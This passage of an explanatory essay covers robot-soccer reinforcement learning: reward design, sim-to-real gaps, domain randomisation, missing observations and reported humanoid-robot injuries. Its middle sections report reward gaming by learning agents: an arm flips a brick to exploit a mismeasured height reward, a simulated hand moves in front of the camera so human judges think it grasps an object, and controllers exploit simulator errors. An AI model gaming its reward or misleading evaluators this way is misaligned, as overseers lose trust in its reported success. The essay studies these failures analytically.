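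The paper also states the purpose of the termination penalty without describing a failure that led to it, but the penalty applies directly to rolling. A player on the ground loses half a point per step, and all its positive rewards are cancelled. A goal scored from the ground earns nothing, so the final reward explicitly excludes the rolling player's method.

The two velocity terms have little to do with winning at soccer. They are shaping rewards, meant to guide a beginner that almost never scores. Haarnoja and colleagues tested these terms by removing them. Without the forward-velocity reward, the scoring skill did not develop, and the full player learned less well. Without the reward for approaching the ball, the full player ended up slightly worse. The scoring skill developed more slowly at first but ended up slightly better, which suggests that a shaping reward can speed up early learning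 and still slightly limit the final result.

The team kept the other terms because it considered them either part of the task or necessary on the physical robots. The effect of the interference penalty, for instance, is therefore unknown.

### What "play soccer" leaves out

People playing soccer don't need to be told to stand up, avoid knocking others over or protect their knees. For the robot, each of these requirements became a separate reward term with its own weight.

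The team handled other requirements outside the reward. They restricted how far each joint could turn so that the robot would be less likely to hit itself. The original forearms were hook-shaped and sometimes caught on the robot's own cables, so the researchers replaced them with smooth printed ones. A designer would be unlikely to foresee this problem before seeing it happen. The team also fitted bumpers to the chest and back.

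A list of penalties that grows in this way covers the failures people have already seen. The knees have their own penalty, but the hips do not. Haarnoja and colleagues report that the robots' performance deteriorated quickly, mainly because hip joints worked loose or joint sensors lost their calibration. The team strengthened the hips mechanically and serviced the robots regularly. A penalty for strain on the hips might also have helped, but nobody reports trying one.

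### A missing requirement or a failed search?

Haarnoja and colleagues put both failures down to exploration, the part of learning in which an algorithm tries out new behaviour. They thought that learning to get up and to play at the same time was too difficult. If so, a reward for goals may have described the task well enough, and the player may have rolled only because the algorithm failed to find the best way to earn that reward.

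An experiment with a simulated robot arm supports this reading. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained the arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm made no progress when it was rewarded only for the finished stack. The researchers then kept the same reward but began each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm sometimes started with the brick almost in place. Every training run now produced a reliable controller within a million steps.

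One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine an algorithm that always finds the highest possible return. If the unwanted behaviour would disappear under that algorithm, the search was at fault, but if it would remain or get worse, the reward was.

A better search would have eliminated the standing player, because one goal is worth far more than standing. The knee gears would still have broken, because the search would have found even more forceful steps and kicks.

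Rolling is a mixed case. If only goals count, the best player would get up and walk when the ball is several metres away. But when lying next to the ball with an open goal in front of it, it would swing a leg from the ground whenever that was quicker and just as likely to succeed. The finished player needs about 0.73 seconds to get up in simulation, and that delay alone reduces the value of a goal by a quarter. Better exploration would make rolling rare, but only a further requirement, such as cancelling goals scored from the ground, would rule it out.

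The ablations do not show how much each cause contributed. The team reported that players with neither the skills nor the extra rewards rolled along the ground, players with only the extra rewards stood still, and players with both played soccer. It did not report results for players that had the skills but were rewarded only for goals. If such players had walked to distant balls but still scored from the ground at close range, that result would have shown the two causes separately.

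### An arm that flipped a brick and a walker with a faulty distance meter

Robots have failed in both ways on other tasks. Before changing the starting positions, Popov and colleagues had tried to help their arm learn with shaping rewards of 0.125 a step for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for having it stacked. They describe three unexpected results. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that earned the early rewards but made stacking impossible. In another, it held the brick without ever stacking it, because letting go would have stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

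That second arm resembles the standing player. If it lets go of the brick and misses ten steps of grasping reward, it loses 2.5 points. A finished stack earns 0.75 more per step than holding the brick, so it would make up the loss in four steps. The arm did not get through the short, unrewarding stretch that came before the higher reward.

In the third case, the arm flipped the brick over. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height above the table, which the researchers had measured from the wrong point on the brick. Turning the brick over presumably raised that point far enough without a proper grasp. Better exploration would not have helped, since flipping earned the reward as surely as lifting did, so the researchers had to correct the measurement.

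Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot that could find a new way of walking within minutes of losing a leg. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, they built a collection of gaits in simulation, sorted by the share of time that each leg touched the ground: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Six legs with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, and they found a gait for about 13,000 of them.

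One combination requires zero ground contact from all six legs, which sounds impossible for a walking robot. According to an often-repeated account, the search found a solution in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. The paper does not describe this gait, and its video captions mention only "unexpected forms of locomotion". If the account is right, the simulator must have counted contact only at the feet. The gait would have been a welcome surprise, because a robot with damaged feet could use it.

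The documented problem was with the physical robot's score, the distance it covered in five seconds as estimated from a camera. When a damaged robot flipped over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction, so falling over could have scored higher than any real gait. Cully and colleagues therefore counted every reading below zero or above two metres as zero. The upper limit was well chosen because the fastest simulated gaits reached about 0.4 m/s, or two metres in five seconds, but a false reading of 1.5 metres would still have counted.

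### Borrowing movements from people

Haarnoja and colleagues overcame the rolling and standing by first teaching the player two skills. Several later systems go further by starting from recordings of human players, which already show upright walking, turning and kicking.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, describe a robot soccer player called SoccerBot. They transferred recordings of human soccer movements to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, and discarded the parts that the robot's motors could not reproduce, which left about 2.5 hours. One network learned to copy these movements. The researchers then compressed what it had learned into a second network, called a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers into positions for all the joints.

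The soccer controller moves the joints indirectly. At each step, another network produces numbers that suit the robot's current posture, the controller adjusts them, and the decoder turns the result into movement. Random actions during training therefore produce variations on human movement instead of thrashing. This helps with exploration because the controller can take a passable step even at the start of training.

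In simulation, the team compared SoccerBot with two other controllers. One had the same task rewards but no human data, and the other also earned reward for resembling the recordings. Each controller attempted each skill 2,500 times.

| Training method | Kicking | Dribbling | Trapping | Moving | Difference from human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 94.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 0.328 |
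| Reward for resembling the recordings | 87.5% | 46.4% | 23.1% | 100.0% | 0.170 |
| SoccerBot | 97.0% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 100.0% | 0.226 |

Human data helped most clearly with dribbling. Without it, the controller never succeeded, and its error in ball speed was 99.8%, about what it would be if the ball never moved. The controller may have learned to do something like stand still, but Shao and colleagues do not say what it did.

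Human recordings did not improve every skill. SoccerBot trapped fewer passes than the controller trained without them, because it tended to meet fast balls with an outstretched leg, and they bounced away. The controller that moved most like a person was by far the worst at trapping. Designers have to decide how much playing ability to give up for human likeness, or the reverse. SoccerBot's human likeness is also partly specific to its training data. On recordings that none of the methods had used, its difference score was 0.554, against 0.575 for the controller trained without human data.

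The recordings did not replace the hand-written requirements either. SoccerBot's reward has 22 terms, compared with eight in the DeepMind soccer experiment. The 22 terms cover four skills and still include terms for an upright torso, hard landings and joint limits, as well as a penalty of 200 for attempts that end in failure. The recordings contain movements but no reasons for choosing one, so a person or another program has to choose whether the robot dribbles or kicks. The robot also trained alone, and neither the recordings nor the reward covers how to behave around an opponent.

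### Learning to walk before seeing a ball

*Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, published in September 2026, describes a system that teaches a simulated robot to walk before teaching it to kick. The robot practises walking without a ball, in every direction, on rough ground and while being pushed. The KAIST team then adds seven kicks based on human clips. Each kick starts from walking and returns to it, so the robot never has to discover walking as a by-product of trying to score.

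While the robot is walking, all the rewards for kicking are switched off. The researchers tested whether turning down the rewards for imitating the kick would be enough. At a tenth of their normal strength, the typical error in backward walking speed rose from 0.46 to 0.58 m/s, and at half strength it rose to 0.79. They tested only one kick, with one training run for each setting, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole system. The finished robot walked almost as well with the seven kicks as without them.

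The kicks were often inaccurate. Seven specialist controllers, one for each kick, put the ball within half a metre of a target five metres away in an average of 33.2% of simulated attempts. After the team merged them into a single controller, the figure dropped to 15.4%. With the merged controller, the robot rarely fell and nearly always hit the ball, but often sent it in the wrong direction. A stable walk solves the rolling player's problem, but accurate kicking needs further training.

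It also leaves a lot to specify. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* lists 28 reward terms for kicking and mentions 22 more for safety and smooth movement. Six of the listed terms deal only with how the robot stands after a kick, including its height, the distance between its feet and the distance between its knees.

These terms interact in ways that are hard to foresee. In one ablation, the researchers kept the penalties for unsafe contact but removed the ones for posture. The robot stood more lopsidedly than when they had removed both, although it stayed upright in at least 99% of attempts in every version. In an earlier version of the system, they had raised the weight on shooting several times over, and the robot could no longer stay on its feet when they moved it to a second simulator. A harder kick also pushes harder on the robot, so the designers had to decide how much power to give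 up for balance. They chose weak, stable kicks, a preference that can't be derived from the instruction to play soccer.

### Letting a language model or human judges supply the reward

Writing 50 reward terms by hand is slow, so designers can use a language model for part of the work. The model receives a description of the task and writes the reward as program code. That reward is used to train a controller, and the model revises the code based on the results. A model trained on a lot of text about soccer would probably include a term for upright posture even if the description didn't mention it, which might have prevented the player from rolling along the ground.

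Someone still has to decide what counts as a good result. If the measure is the number of goals, a revision that makes the player roll faster will look like progress. The model also needs information about the particular robot that general knowledge of soccer does not include, such as the load at which an OP3's knee gears break.

People can also judge behaviour without describing what they want. In a common method, they watch two short clips and choose the better one. A network then learns a reward that fits their choices. If it assigns total rewards of R₁ and R₂ to the clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

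e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the first clip scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance of it being chosen is 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual choices, and the robot then learns from the network's reward as usual.

Having people judge a robot's behaviour can be cheap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) puts 5,000 judgements at roughly five hours of work (about 3.6 seconds each), or about $36 at the US minimum wage. This method suits soccer well, since anyone can see within a few seconds that a player is rolling, and no designer has to predict the rolling.

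But judges can assess only what the clips show them. In early work on the method, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the camera and the object, because judges approved of clips in which it appeared to be holding the object.

A second camera might have exposed the hand, but some faults are not visible from any angle. The simulated soccer players' forceful steps broke knee gears only on the physical robots, so judges watching the simulation would have had no reason to mark those steps down.

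## Differences between the simulator and the real pitch

The knee gears survived in simulation because the simulator calculated the forces on them but not the resulting damage. A physics simulator calculates how a robot's parts move in response to motors, gravity and contact, one short time step after another. Its designers leave out what seems minor, such as looseness in a joint or a fading battery. Training cannot correct for these omissions, because every reward comes from the same calculations.

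### Why training favours the simulator's mistakes

Training also tends to select simulator errors that make the robot look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 different gaits would all carry the real robot at 0.50 m/s, but the simulated speed of each is off by a random amount, typically 0.05 m/s in either direction. The gait that looks fastest will reach about 0.66 m/s in simulation and still walk at 0.50 m/s on the floor. With only ten gaits, the fastest would reach about 0.58 m/s in simulation. Real training doesn't draw gaits at random, but it also keeps whatever scores best in the simulator, so a longer search can find larger errors.

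Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a version of their camera-guided player without recordings of human movement. During kicks, the robot moved violently and rapidly tapped one foot then the other on the ground. The researchers warn that such training can produce movements that earn high rewards in simulation but are physically implausible. They did not trace the tapping to a particular error. Simulated contact is a plausible source, since a simulator can only approximate the brief collision between a foot and the floor, and rapid tapping repeats any small error many times a second.

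The researchers left the simulator's physics unchanged and rewarded the robot for movements that resembled those in 106 seconds of recordings of people walking and kicking. To judge the resemblance, a second network learned to distinguish the robot's movements from the recorded ones. People made the recorded movements under real physics, so a robot that stays close to them is less likely to depend on a simulator error.

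Designers can also limit how much reward a robot gains from an exploit. Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, rewarded a simulated humanoid for the speed of the ball towards the goal, but gave no extra reward above 6 m/s. Without that cap, the robot could have earned more reward by making the ball move excessively fast.

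Testing a controller in a second simulator can reveal that it depends on the one it was trained in. *HierKick* (2026) reports that a kicking controller trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in 95.2% of trials there and 89.8% in MuJoCo, another physics simulator. With 20,000 trials per configuration, chance cannot explain the difference. Both programs apply the same laws of motion but approximate them differently. On the real robot, the success rate fell to 80.0%. *HierKick* attributes this further drop to turf friction, the ball's rebound and other physical uncertainties.

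### What changed on the real robot

Haarnoja and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and the real pitch with a get-up-and-shoot trial. The robot started face down in its own half, with the ball at the centre of the pitch, and had ten seconds to get up and score past a stationary opponent standing to one side. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts (70%) in simulation and 29 of 50 (58%) on the real pitch. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so all 21 failures came after it had reached the ball. It reached the ball in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 in simulation.

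The 12-point difference is uncertain. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary if the team repeated the trials, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 0.095

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −7 to +31 points, so the true loss could be almost a third of all attempts, or there could be no loss.

The team also compared four separate movements:

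| Movement | Simulation | Real robot | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 13% faster |
| Turning | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 11% slower |
| Getting up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s | 28% longer |
| Kicking from standing | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 5% slower |

The change in walking speed is almost six times its standard error, and it is the only one clearly larger than chance would produce. The other three changes are all less than twice their standard errors. The clearest difference was in the real robot's favour, so an inaccurate simulator can make a robot look worse than it is.

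A preliminary version that used the robot's own camera showed a wider gap between simulation and reality. For training, the researchers built a visual model of their laboratory from photographs and added computer-generated images of the ball and the opponent. They varied the ball's colour and used photographs from different times so that the controller would tolerate changes in lighting and background. In a penalty trial from fixed starting positions, the robot scored 10 out of 10 in simulation and 6 out of 10 in reality. Three of the four misses hit the post. The goal was 0.8 m wide and 2.5 m away, so a shot aimed at the middle goes wide if its direction is off by more than about 9 degrees. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that visual differences and sensor noise could explain the result.

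### Batteries, hips and late commands

Some differences were too small to notice by watching the robot but still affected how it played. The simulated motors delivered exactly the torque, or turning force, that the joint's control loop specified. The real ones set a voltage, and the resulting torque depends partly on the battery. The players' behaviour was so sensitive to the charge level that each charge lasted only five to ten minutes of play.

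Wear had a similar effect. When the hips loosened or the joint sensors lost their calibration, the joint angles the controller received no longer matched the position of the legs. On a leg 25 cm long, an error of 2.9 degrees at the hip moves the foot by about 1.3 cm, and the controller has no separate measurement of where the foot is.

Timing also differed. The controller was supposed to send a command every 25 milliseconds, but the robot's small onboard computer often missed the deadline. A robot turning at 2.85 rad/s rotates about 4 degrees in 25 milliseconds, so a late command suits a posture the robot is no longer in. The standard control software had also caused unpredictable delays, but the team had already replaced it.

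### Measuring the motors

One way to narrow the gap is system identification, which means measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match. Haarnoja and colleagues attached a known load to a motor, made it swing back and forth at various frequencies, and adjusted five numbers until the simulated joint moved in the same way. Leaving out friction and the motor's own inertia, the resulting model is roughly

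torque = 21.1 × (target angle − actual angle) − 1.084 × joint speed

with angles in radians and torque limited to 4.1 newton metres. A joint at rest 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) from its target receives about 2.1 newton metres, and the motor reaches its limit at about 11 degrees.

The simulated motor controls torque, while the real one controls voltage, but the simulation matched the measurements well enough. The researchers think this is because the network sends only target angles, and a much faster control loop in the motor corrects the joint between commands. For example, a joint holding up a load of 1 newton metre stops 2.7 degrees short of its target. If the real motor is 10% weaker than the simulated one, the joint stops 3.0 degrees short. The controller can easily tolerate this 0.3-degree difference.

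The team also tried letting the network set the motor current directly. This removes the fast correction, so any error in the motor model affects the movement until the network's next command. The gap between the simulator and the real robot was then too large for the transfer to work.

### Varying what cannot be measured

Measurement cannot remove every difference, because robots differ from one another and change with use. In domain randomisation, designers train the controller across a range of simulated conditions, hoping that the real conditions fall within it. In the DeepMind soccer experiment, the simulator drew new values for these conditions at the start of each attempt and kept them until the end. The table compares the experiment's ranges with those Wang and colleagues used for a larger robot, the 30 kg Booster T1.

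| Quantity | Haarnoja and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Floor: 0.5 to 1.0 | Feet: 0 to 1.0 |
| Joint offset | Up to 2.9° either way | Up to 2.9° either way |
| Mass | Up to 0.5 kg added to a 3.5 kg robot | Torso ±5%, other parts ±2% |
| Delay | Observations: 10 to 50 ms | Actions: 0 to 20 ms |
| Motion sensor | Tilted up to 2°, moved up to 5 mm | Not listed |
| Motor stiffness and damping | Not listed | ±5% |
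| Ball | Not listed | Mass 0.40 to 0.45 kg; friction 0.1 to 0.3; bounce from none to perfect |

Haarnoja and colleagues also pushed the simulated robot at a random point on its torso every one to three seconds, for 0.05 to 0.15 seconds each time. They give the strength of each push as 5 to 15 newton metres but call it a force, so they may mean newtons. If so, the hardest push would change the speed of a free 3.5 kg body by 0.64 m/s, more than the robot's walking speed.

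Controllers trained without either the variation or the pushes fell every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score. The team removed both at once, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. Even with both, the robots were still sensitive to battery charge, perhaps because the team did not vary motor strength.

Adding variation during training does not guarantee that a controller will work on the real robot. Spraggett (2023), in *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, trained a 50 cm humanoid in simulation, where it kicked accurately in 90% of attempts, compared with 40% for the previous method, and its walking speed rose from 0.1 to 1.0 m/s. Spraggett then retrained the controllers with random noise in all the simulator's parameters, including gravity, and in all the sensor readings, but they still failed to transfer to the real robot. Spraggett attributes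 this to large differences between the training and test settings but does not identify them. The simulated walking speed might have been a warning, since it was 75% higher than that of the real OP3, a robot of almost the same height. Spraggett also considered some of the kicking and walking movements infeasible.

Randomisation can only vary what the simulator represents. For SoccerBot, Shao and colleagues measured how quickly a real ball slowed down on their test surface. The measurements fell within the range they had simulated, a loss of 0.097 to 0.167 m/s each second. That range is wide: a ball kicked at 2 m/s would roll about 21 m at one end of it and 12 m at the other. But the real ball left the robot's foot faster than the simulated one. The researchers point out that an inflated ball deforms when a foot hits it. Their simulated ball was rigid, so varying its friction could not reproduce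 that deformation.

### How too much variation makes a robot timid

Haarnoja and colleagues deliberately varied only a few quantities in the simulator. They expected that too much variation would produce a conservative controller that performed worse overall, but they did not measure this effect.

Suppose a fast gait earns 100 points when floor friction is at least 0.6 and nothing on a more slippery floor, where the robot falls. A cautious gait earns 60 points everywhere. If friction in the simulator varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.0, the fast gait works in 80% of attempts and averages 80 points, so training selects it. If the designers widen the range to 0.1 to 1.0, the fast gait works in only 44% of attempts and averages 44 points, so training selects the cautious gait. On a real floor with a friction of 0.8, the robot then earns 60 points when it could have earned 100.

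The robot has to compromise because its controller can't detect which floor it is on. A record of recent movement can help, since a foot that has just slipped is evidence of how slippery the floor is. The DeepMind player's observation covers an eighth of a second of its own movement. Wang and colleagues gave their controller a full second and trained part of the network to estimate quantities the robot can't sense directly, including its simulated mass and the friction acting on the ball. A controller that can estimate the current conditions can adjust its movement to them instead of using one cautious compromise for the whole range.

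### Playing by camera in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems apply the same approach to vision. In Wang and colleagues' system, a separate program finds the ball in the camera image and passes only its estimated position to the controller. The simulator therefore needs to reproduce the errors in that estimate, but it doesn't need to generate images.

To measure those mistakes, the researchers recorded about an hour of detections while a person moved a ball around the field and a motion-capture system tracked its true position. The typical error was 14.9 cm plus 12.4 cm for every metre of distance, or 27 cm for a ball 1 m away and 77 cm for one 5 m away. Each estimate arrived 116 milliseconds late on average, and a ball rolling at 0.5 m/s moves 6 cm in that time. The program also missed the ball about 10% of the time when it was in view. Training with these faults taught the network to combine successive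 estimates. In simulated tests, this reduced the error in the last second before a kick from 34 to 19 cm, which is less than the 23 cm length of the part of the foot that strikes the ball.

The team tested the real robot with the ball in 14 positions, ten times each. It scored in about 80–90% of attempts from the front of the field and 60–70% from the back, similar to the simulated results, and never fell. It also kicked balls on grass, stone, soil, asphalt and rubber, although the researchers report no success rates for these surfaces.

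News reports in August 2026 described a robot that could score against a human goalkeeper. They were based on a study in *Science Robotics*, which Wang and colleagues had posted as a preprint in November 2025. The researchers mention only occasional goals against the goalkeeper and, as the Swiss news site Watson notes in *Dieser Fussball-Roboter kann einen menschlichen Torwart bezwingen* ("This soccer robot can beat a human goalkeeper"), give no scoring rate for those games. The 80–90% figure comes from separate tests, for which they mention no goalkeeper.

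Xu and colleagues used the same model of robot but trained it in stages. A "teacher" controller first learned with the ball's exact position. A "student" then learned to copy it from noisy positions that arrived only ten times a second and disappeared when the ball was out of view. The student scored in 52.3% of simulated attempts. After further practice with the noise, it reached 79.5%, close to the teacher's 81.1%. Because the robot had been turning sharply and kicking too violently, the researchers also used this last stage to cap the penalty it could incur for rough movement at any step. The cap raised the success rate to 79.5%, from 64.8% with a fixed weight for those penalties, and more than halved the energy used. The real robot scored 10 goals in 15 attempts, with three attempts from each of five ball positions.

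| Camera-based system | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues, early version | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Xu and colleagues | 79.5% of 4,050 attempts | 10 of 15 |
| *HierKick* | 95.2% | 80.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | About 90% near the goal | 80–90% from the front, 60–70% from the back |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the systems. Even within a row, the simulated and real results are not always closely comparable. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used different ball positions in the two settings, and 15 real attempts leave a wide margin of error.

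Moving balls remain difficult. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the robot scored more than half the time when the ball rolled across its path at less than 0.5 m/s, and less often at higher speeds. The real robot did better than the simulated one, but its test was easier because friction slowed the ball during the chase, while the simulated ball kept a constant speed.

Losing sight of the ball just before a kick also causes failures. In simulation, the robot still kicked the ball in more than 90% of attempts after losing sight of it for up to 0.3 seconds. After longer gaps, it failed to kick in about 40% of attempts. The real robot behaved similarly, and after about 0.6 seconds it abandoned its approach and turned around to search. Its estimate of its own position could also be off by about a metre, which is a large error when aiming from a distance at a goal 2.6 m wide.

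In competition, the Tsinghua team combined the learned controller with hand-written rules. In the 2025 matches, a scripted program chose one attacker and switched on the controller only when the ball was near and the space in front of the robot was clear enough to avoid an illegal collision. The controller could not check for clear space because it does not observe other players. The team's robots scored 76 goals and conceded 11 across two tournaments in 2025, and the team defended its RoboCup title in July 2026, as Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*.

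## People and events that the robot's inputs leave out

Unlike the Tsinghua team's kicking controller, the DeepMind player receives information about its opponent, and it manoeuvres around that opponent well. But it receives none about anyone else on the pitch or in the room.

### What the DeepMind player observes

Apart from the readings from the robot's own body, the controller receives 22 numbers about the game at each step:

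| Observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position of the ball | 2 |
| Velocity of the ball | 2 |
| Position of the opponent | 2 |
| Velocity of the opponent | 2 |
| Positions of the two goals | 4 |
| The robot's own velocity, over the last five steps | 10 |

Each position is a pair of horizontal coordinates measured from the robot. The cameras around the pitch track reflective markers on the two robots' vests and reflective stickers on the ball, and Haarnoja and colleagues pass on only the positions of these three objects. A person without markers has no effect on any of the 22 numbers.

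This has a simple formal consequence. Let s be the complete situation, including everything in the room, and let φ(s) be the observation taken from it. The controller, written π, works from φ(s) alone. For any two situations s and s′, therefore,

if φ(s) = φ(s′), then π(φ(s)) = π(φ(s′))

If the controller chooses its actions partly at random, each action has the same probability in both situations. More training cannot change this, because training adjusts π and leaves φ as it was. A better reward has only a limited effect. If the designers penalise collisions with people, the controller loses points in some attempts but cannot tell beforehand which ones. It can at most learn to move more carefully all the time, as with the cautious gait on a floor of unknown friction.

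In one test on the real robot, four input numbers were enough for it to avoid an opponent. The researchers placed a stationary opponent halfway between the robot and the ball, and the robot walked around it in all 10 trials and scored in 9. In 14 control trials, with the opponent off to one side, the robot went straight to the ball every time and scored in 13. The robot would have walked into a chair without markers, because its inputs would not have included the chair.

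### A child walks onto the pitch

This section uses a thought experiment, and nobody has reported such an event with these robots. Suppose a child stands 1 m in front of the robot, between it and the ball, while the opponent is elsewhere. At 0.57 m/s, the robot covers that metre in about 1.75 seconds. In that time, the controller issues the same 70 commands it would have issued if the child were not there.

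If the robot's inputs leave out a person, that person first affects them on contact, when the robot's acceleration and joint angles shift. Random pushes during training produced similar readings, and the controller learned to keep its balance and continue. It would probably respond to a collision with a person in the same way.

Suppose the child picks up the ball. The robot's inputs don't include the ball's height, so a ball held at waist level gives the same two numbers as a ball on the floor directly below it. As long as the cameras can still see the stickers, the robot will walk towards the child and kick at the spot under the ball, where the child's feet are. A spectator might take this for aggression, but the controller is doing what it does with any ball.

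An OP3 is light and walks slowly, so the child would probably be unhurt. The same argument applies to a 30 kg robot such as the Booster T1.

The engineers could track the child and enter the child's position in place of the opponent's. The robot would then walk around a child who was in the way, but it would also try to block the child's shots. It would lose all information about the real opponent, because the observation has room for only one opponent's position.

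### Unseen, unfamiliar or unrewarded

Adding a sensor would not be enough to protect the child. A child would have been visible to the DeepMind team's early camera version, but the only moving things in its training images were the ball and the opponent. No training attempt went better or worse because a person was in view, so training did not shape the controller's response to people. It might treat the child as background or mistake the child for the opponent, and only a test could show how it would respond.

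Suppose the designers then add simulated children to the training. The controller can now learn what happens when a child is in the way, but if the reward has no term for children, it learns only how much they slow the robot down. A goal four seconds away is worth 200 points. If walking around the child takes an extra second, the goal is worth 134. If bumping into the child takes no extra time, the robot earns more by walking straight on.

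A large enough penalty for collisions could reverse this. If the collision comes one second after the robot chooses its path, discounting reduces the penalty by a third, so it needs to be about 100 points to outweigh what the robot loses by taking the detour. If walking straight on hits the child only one time in 20, the penalty has to be about 2,000 points, twice the value of a goal. The existing penalty for interfering with an opponent does not apply to anyone else.

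| What is missing | Example | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not sense the child | The player that relies on motion capture | A sensor that detects people without markers |
| The controller has not learned that the child matters | The early camera version | Training attempts with children in view |
| The reward gives the child no weight | Training with simulated children but no penalty | A penalty that outweighs the time saved |

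The robot needs all three. A controller can't learn to avoid children it can't detect, however large the penalty for hitting them, and even with a good camera it won't learn to avoid them if it loses no points for hitting them.

### Matches in Beijing and Incheon

Competition reports describe robots doing many things that make sense for a soccer player, but at the wrong moment. Reporters seldom know the cause, and those cited in this section do not say whether a learned or a scripted part of the system was responsible.

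In June 2025, four teams of 1.2 m tall Booster T1 humanoids played three-a-side soccer without human control at the RoBoLeague tournament in Beijing. IBM describes slow-motion collisions and a player that dribbled the ball into an empty net. The robots could get up after a fall, but Newsday reports that staff still had to carry several off on stretchers. The Independent puts the number at two. Robots can collide like this without either being faulty. If two controllers each steer towards the ball and neither takes account of other players, the robots will meet there.

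The Straits Times' *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds in South Korea* describes a robot at RoboCup 2026 in Incheon that barged into the goalkeeper and knocked it down. Running at the ball is usually right, but it becomes a foul when a goalkeeper is standing in the way. The robot can avoid this only if the goalkeeper's position affects its path.

The same report shows one way to supply missing information. When a shot went out of play, the referee shouted "Stop!" and every robot froze. The robots had not understood the shout, but team members hear the referee's commands and relay them to the robots through software. Someone could stop play in the same way for a child on the pitch, if they noticed the child in time and sent the command.

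Organisers also adapt the rules to what the robots can handle. A five-a-side competition in Beijing in August 2025 had a rulebook of nearly 70 pages, according to TRT World's *AI-powered humanoid robots play world's first football match in China*. The rules allowed more physical contact than human soccer does. After a free kick, opponents had to wait ten seconds before challenging for the ball, which gave the kicking team time to carry out its move.

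Some errors involve finding the ball or the goal. Yang and Li (2026) report in *开场十几秒进首球！首届北京市中学生人形机器人足球赛冠军出炉* that at the final of a Beijing school competition in July 2026, a goalkeeper kept facing its own goalpost, a striker kicked at thin air and some players could not find the ball. The students could not change the robots' code during a match, so a robot stuck in this way might stay stuck. In August, at the Ice Ribbon skating hall, a player walked up to the ball and looked left and right while an opponent strode forward and shot, according to People's Daily's *北京の「アイスリボン」で「完全自律型」ロボットサッカー大会が開催* (2026). Looking around before a kick is reasonable when nobody is nearby.

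In a penalty shoot-out in Shanghai in June 2026, one robot's shot rolled towards a referee at the side of the pitch. Chen (2026), in *科技盛会上的人形机器人“世界杯*, attributes this to poor force and direction, so the shot would have gone astray even if the robot had known about the referee. A product manager from one of the teams told Chen that, in each cycle of about ten milliseconds, a robot has to observe its surroundings, track the ball, judge where the goalkeeper is standing, calculate the angle and coordinate its body for the shot. That list does not include the referee, but this shot is not evidence that the omission caused any harm.

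### Injuries at demonstrations

Information missing from a robot's inputs matters more when the robot is heavy and people are nearby. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026. Several people have already been hurt at tests and shows, most of them by the G1, a humanoid of about 32 kg from the Chinese company Unitree, or by a robot that resembled it.

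In December 2025, a G1 kicked an engineer during a test in which it was copying a person's movements. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, an entry in its incident monitor, lists news reports that disagree about the cause. One blames a technical delay and another a misjudged distance. One headline says the robot then crouched as if in pain, which suggests that it was still copying the engineer. A delay is plausible, because a person who kicks and then steps forward could be hit by the robot's late copy of the kick. Some of the monitor's AI-written summaries call the robot autonomous or partly autonomous, but the kick began as a human movement.

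On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi, China. It was performing martial-arts movements close to children, without clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. The database's editors think the robot was probably a G1 and say nobody has established the exact cause. They list remote-control systems among the technologies that may have been involved.

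In a more serious case reported in August, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial-arts demonstration at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, and she lost four teeth. The family settled with the museum's operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*. It is unclear from the summary whether the robot was following a stored routine or a person's commands.

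Someone had chosen or demonstrated the kicks in the martial-arts routines in Urumqi and Xiangyang, so the kicks were not emergent behaviour, although a learned controller may have kept the robots balanced while they performed them. If the robots were following stored routines, the most likely fault is that nothing checked whether a person was within reach before the leg swung.

A less publicised case from February 2026 comes closer to learned behaviour. A G1 lost its balance in front of an audience and hit a man in the face as it fell, causing heavy bleeding, according to Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026). The newspaper also quotes a social media post that says the robot instead hit him while trying to get up, because its training had taught it to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

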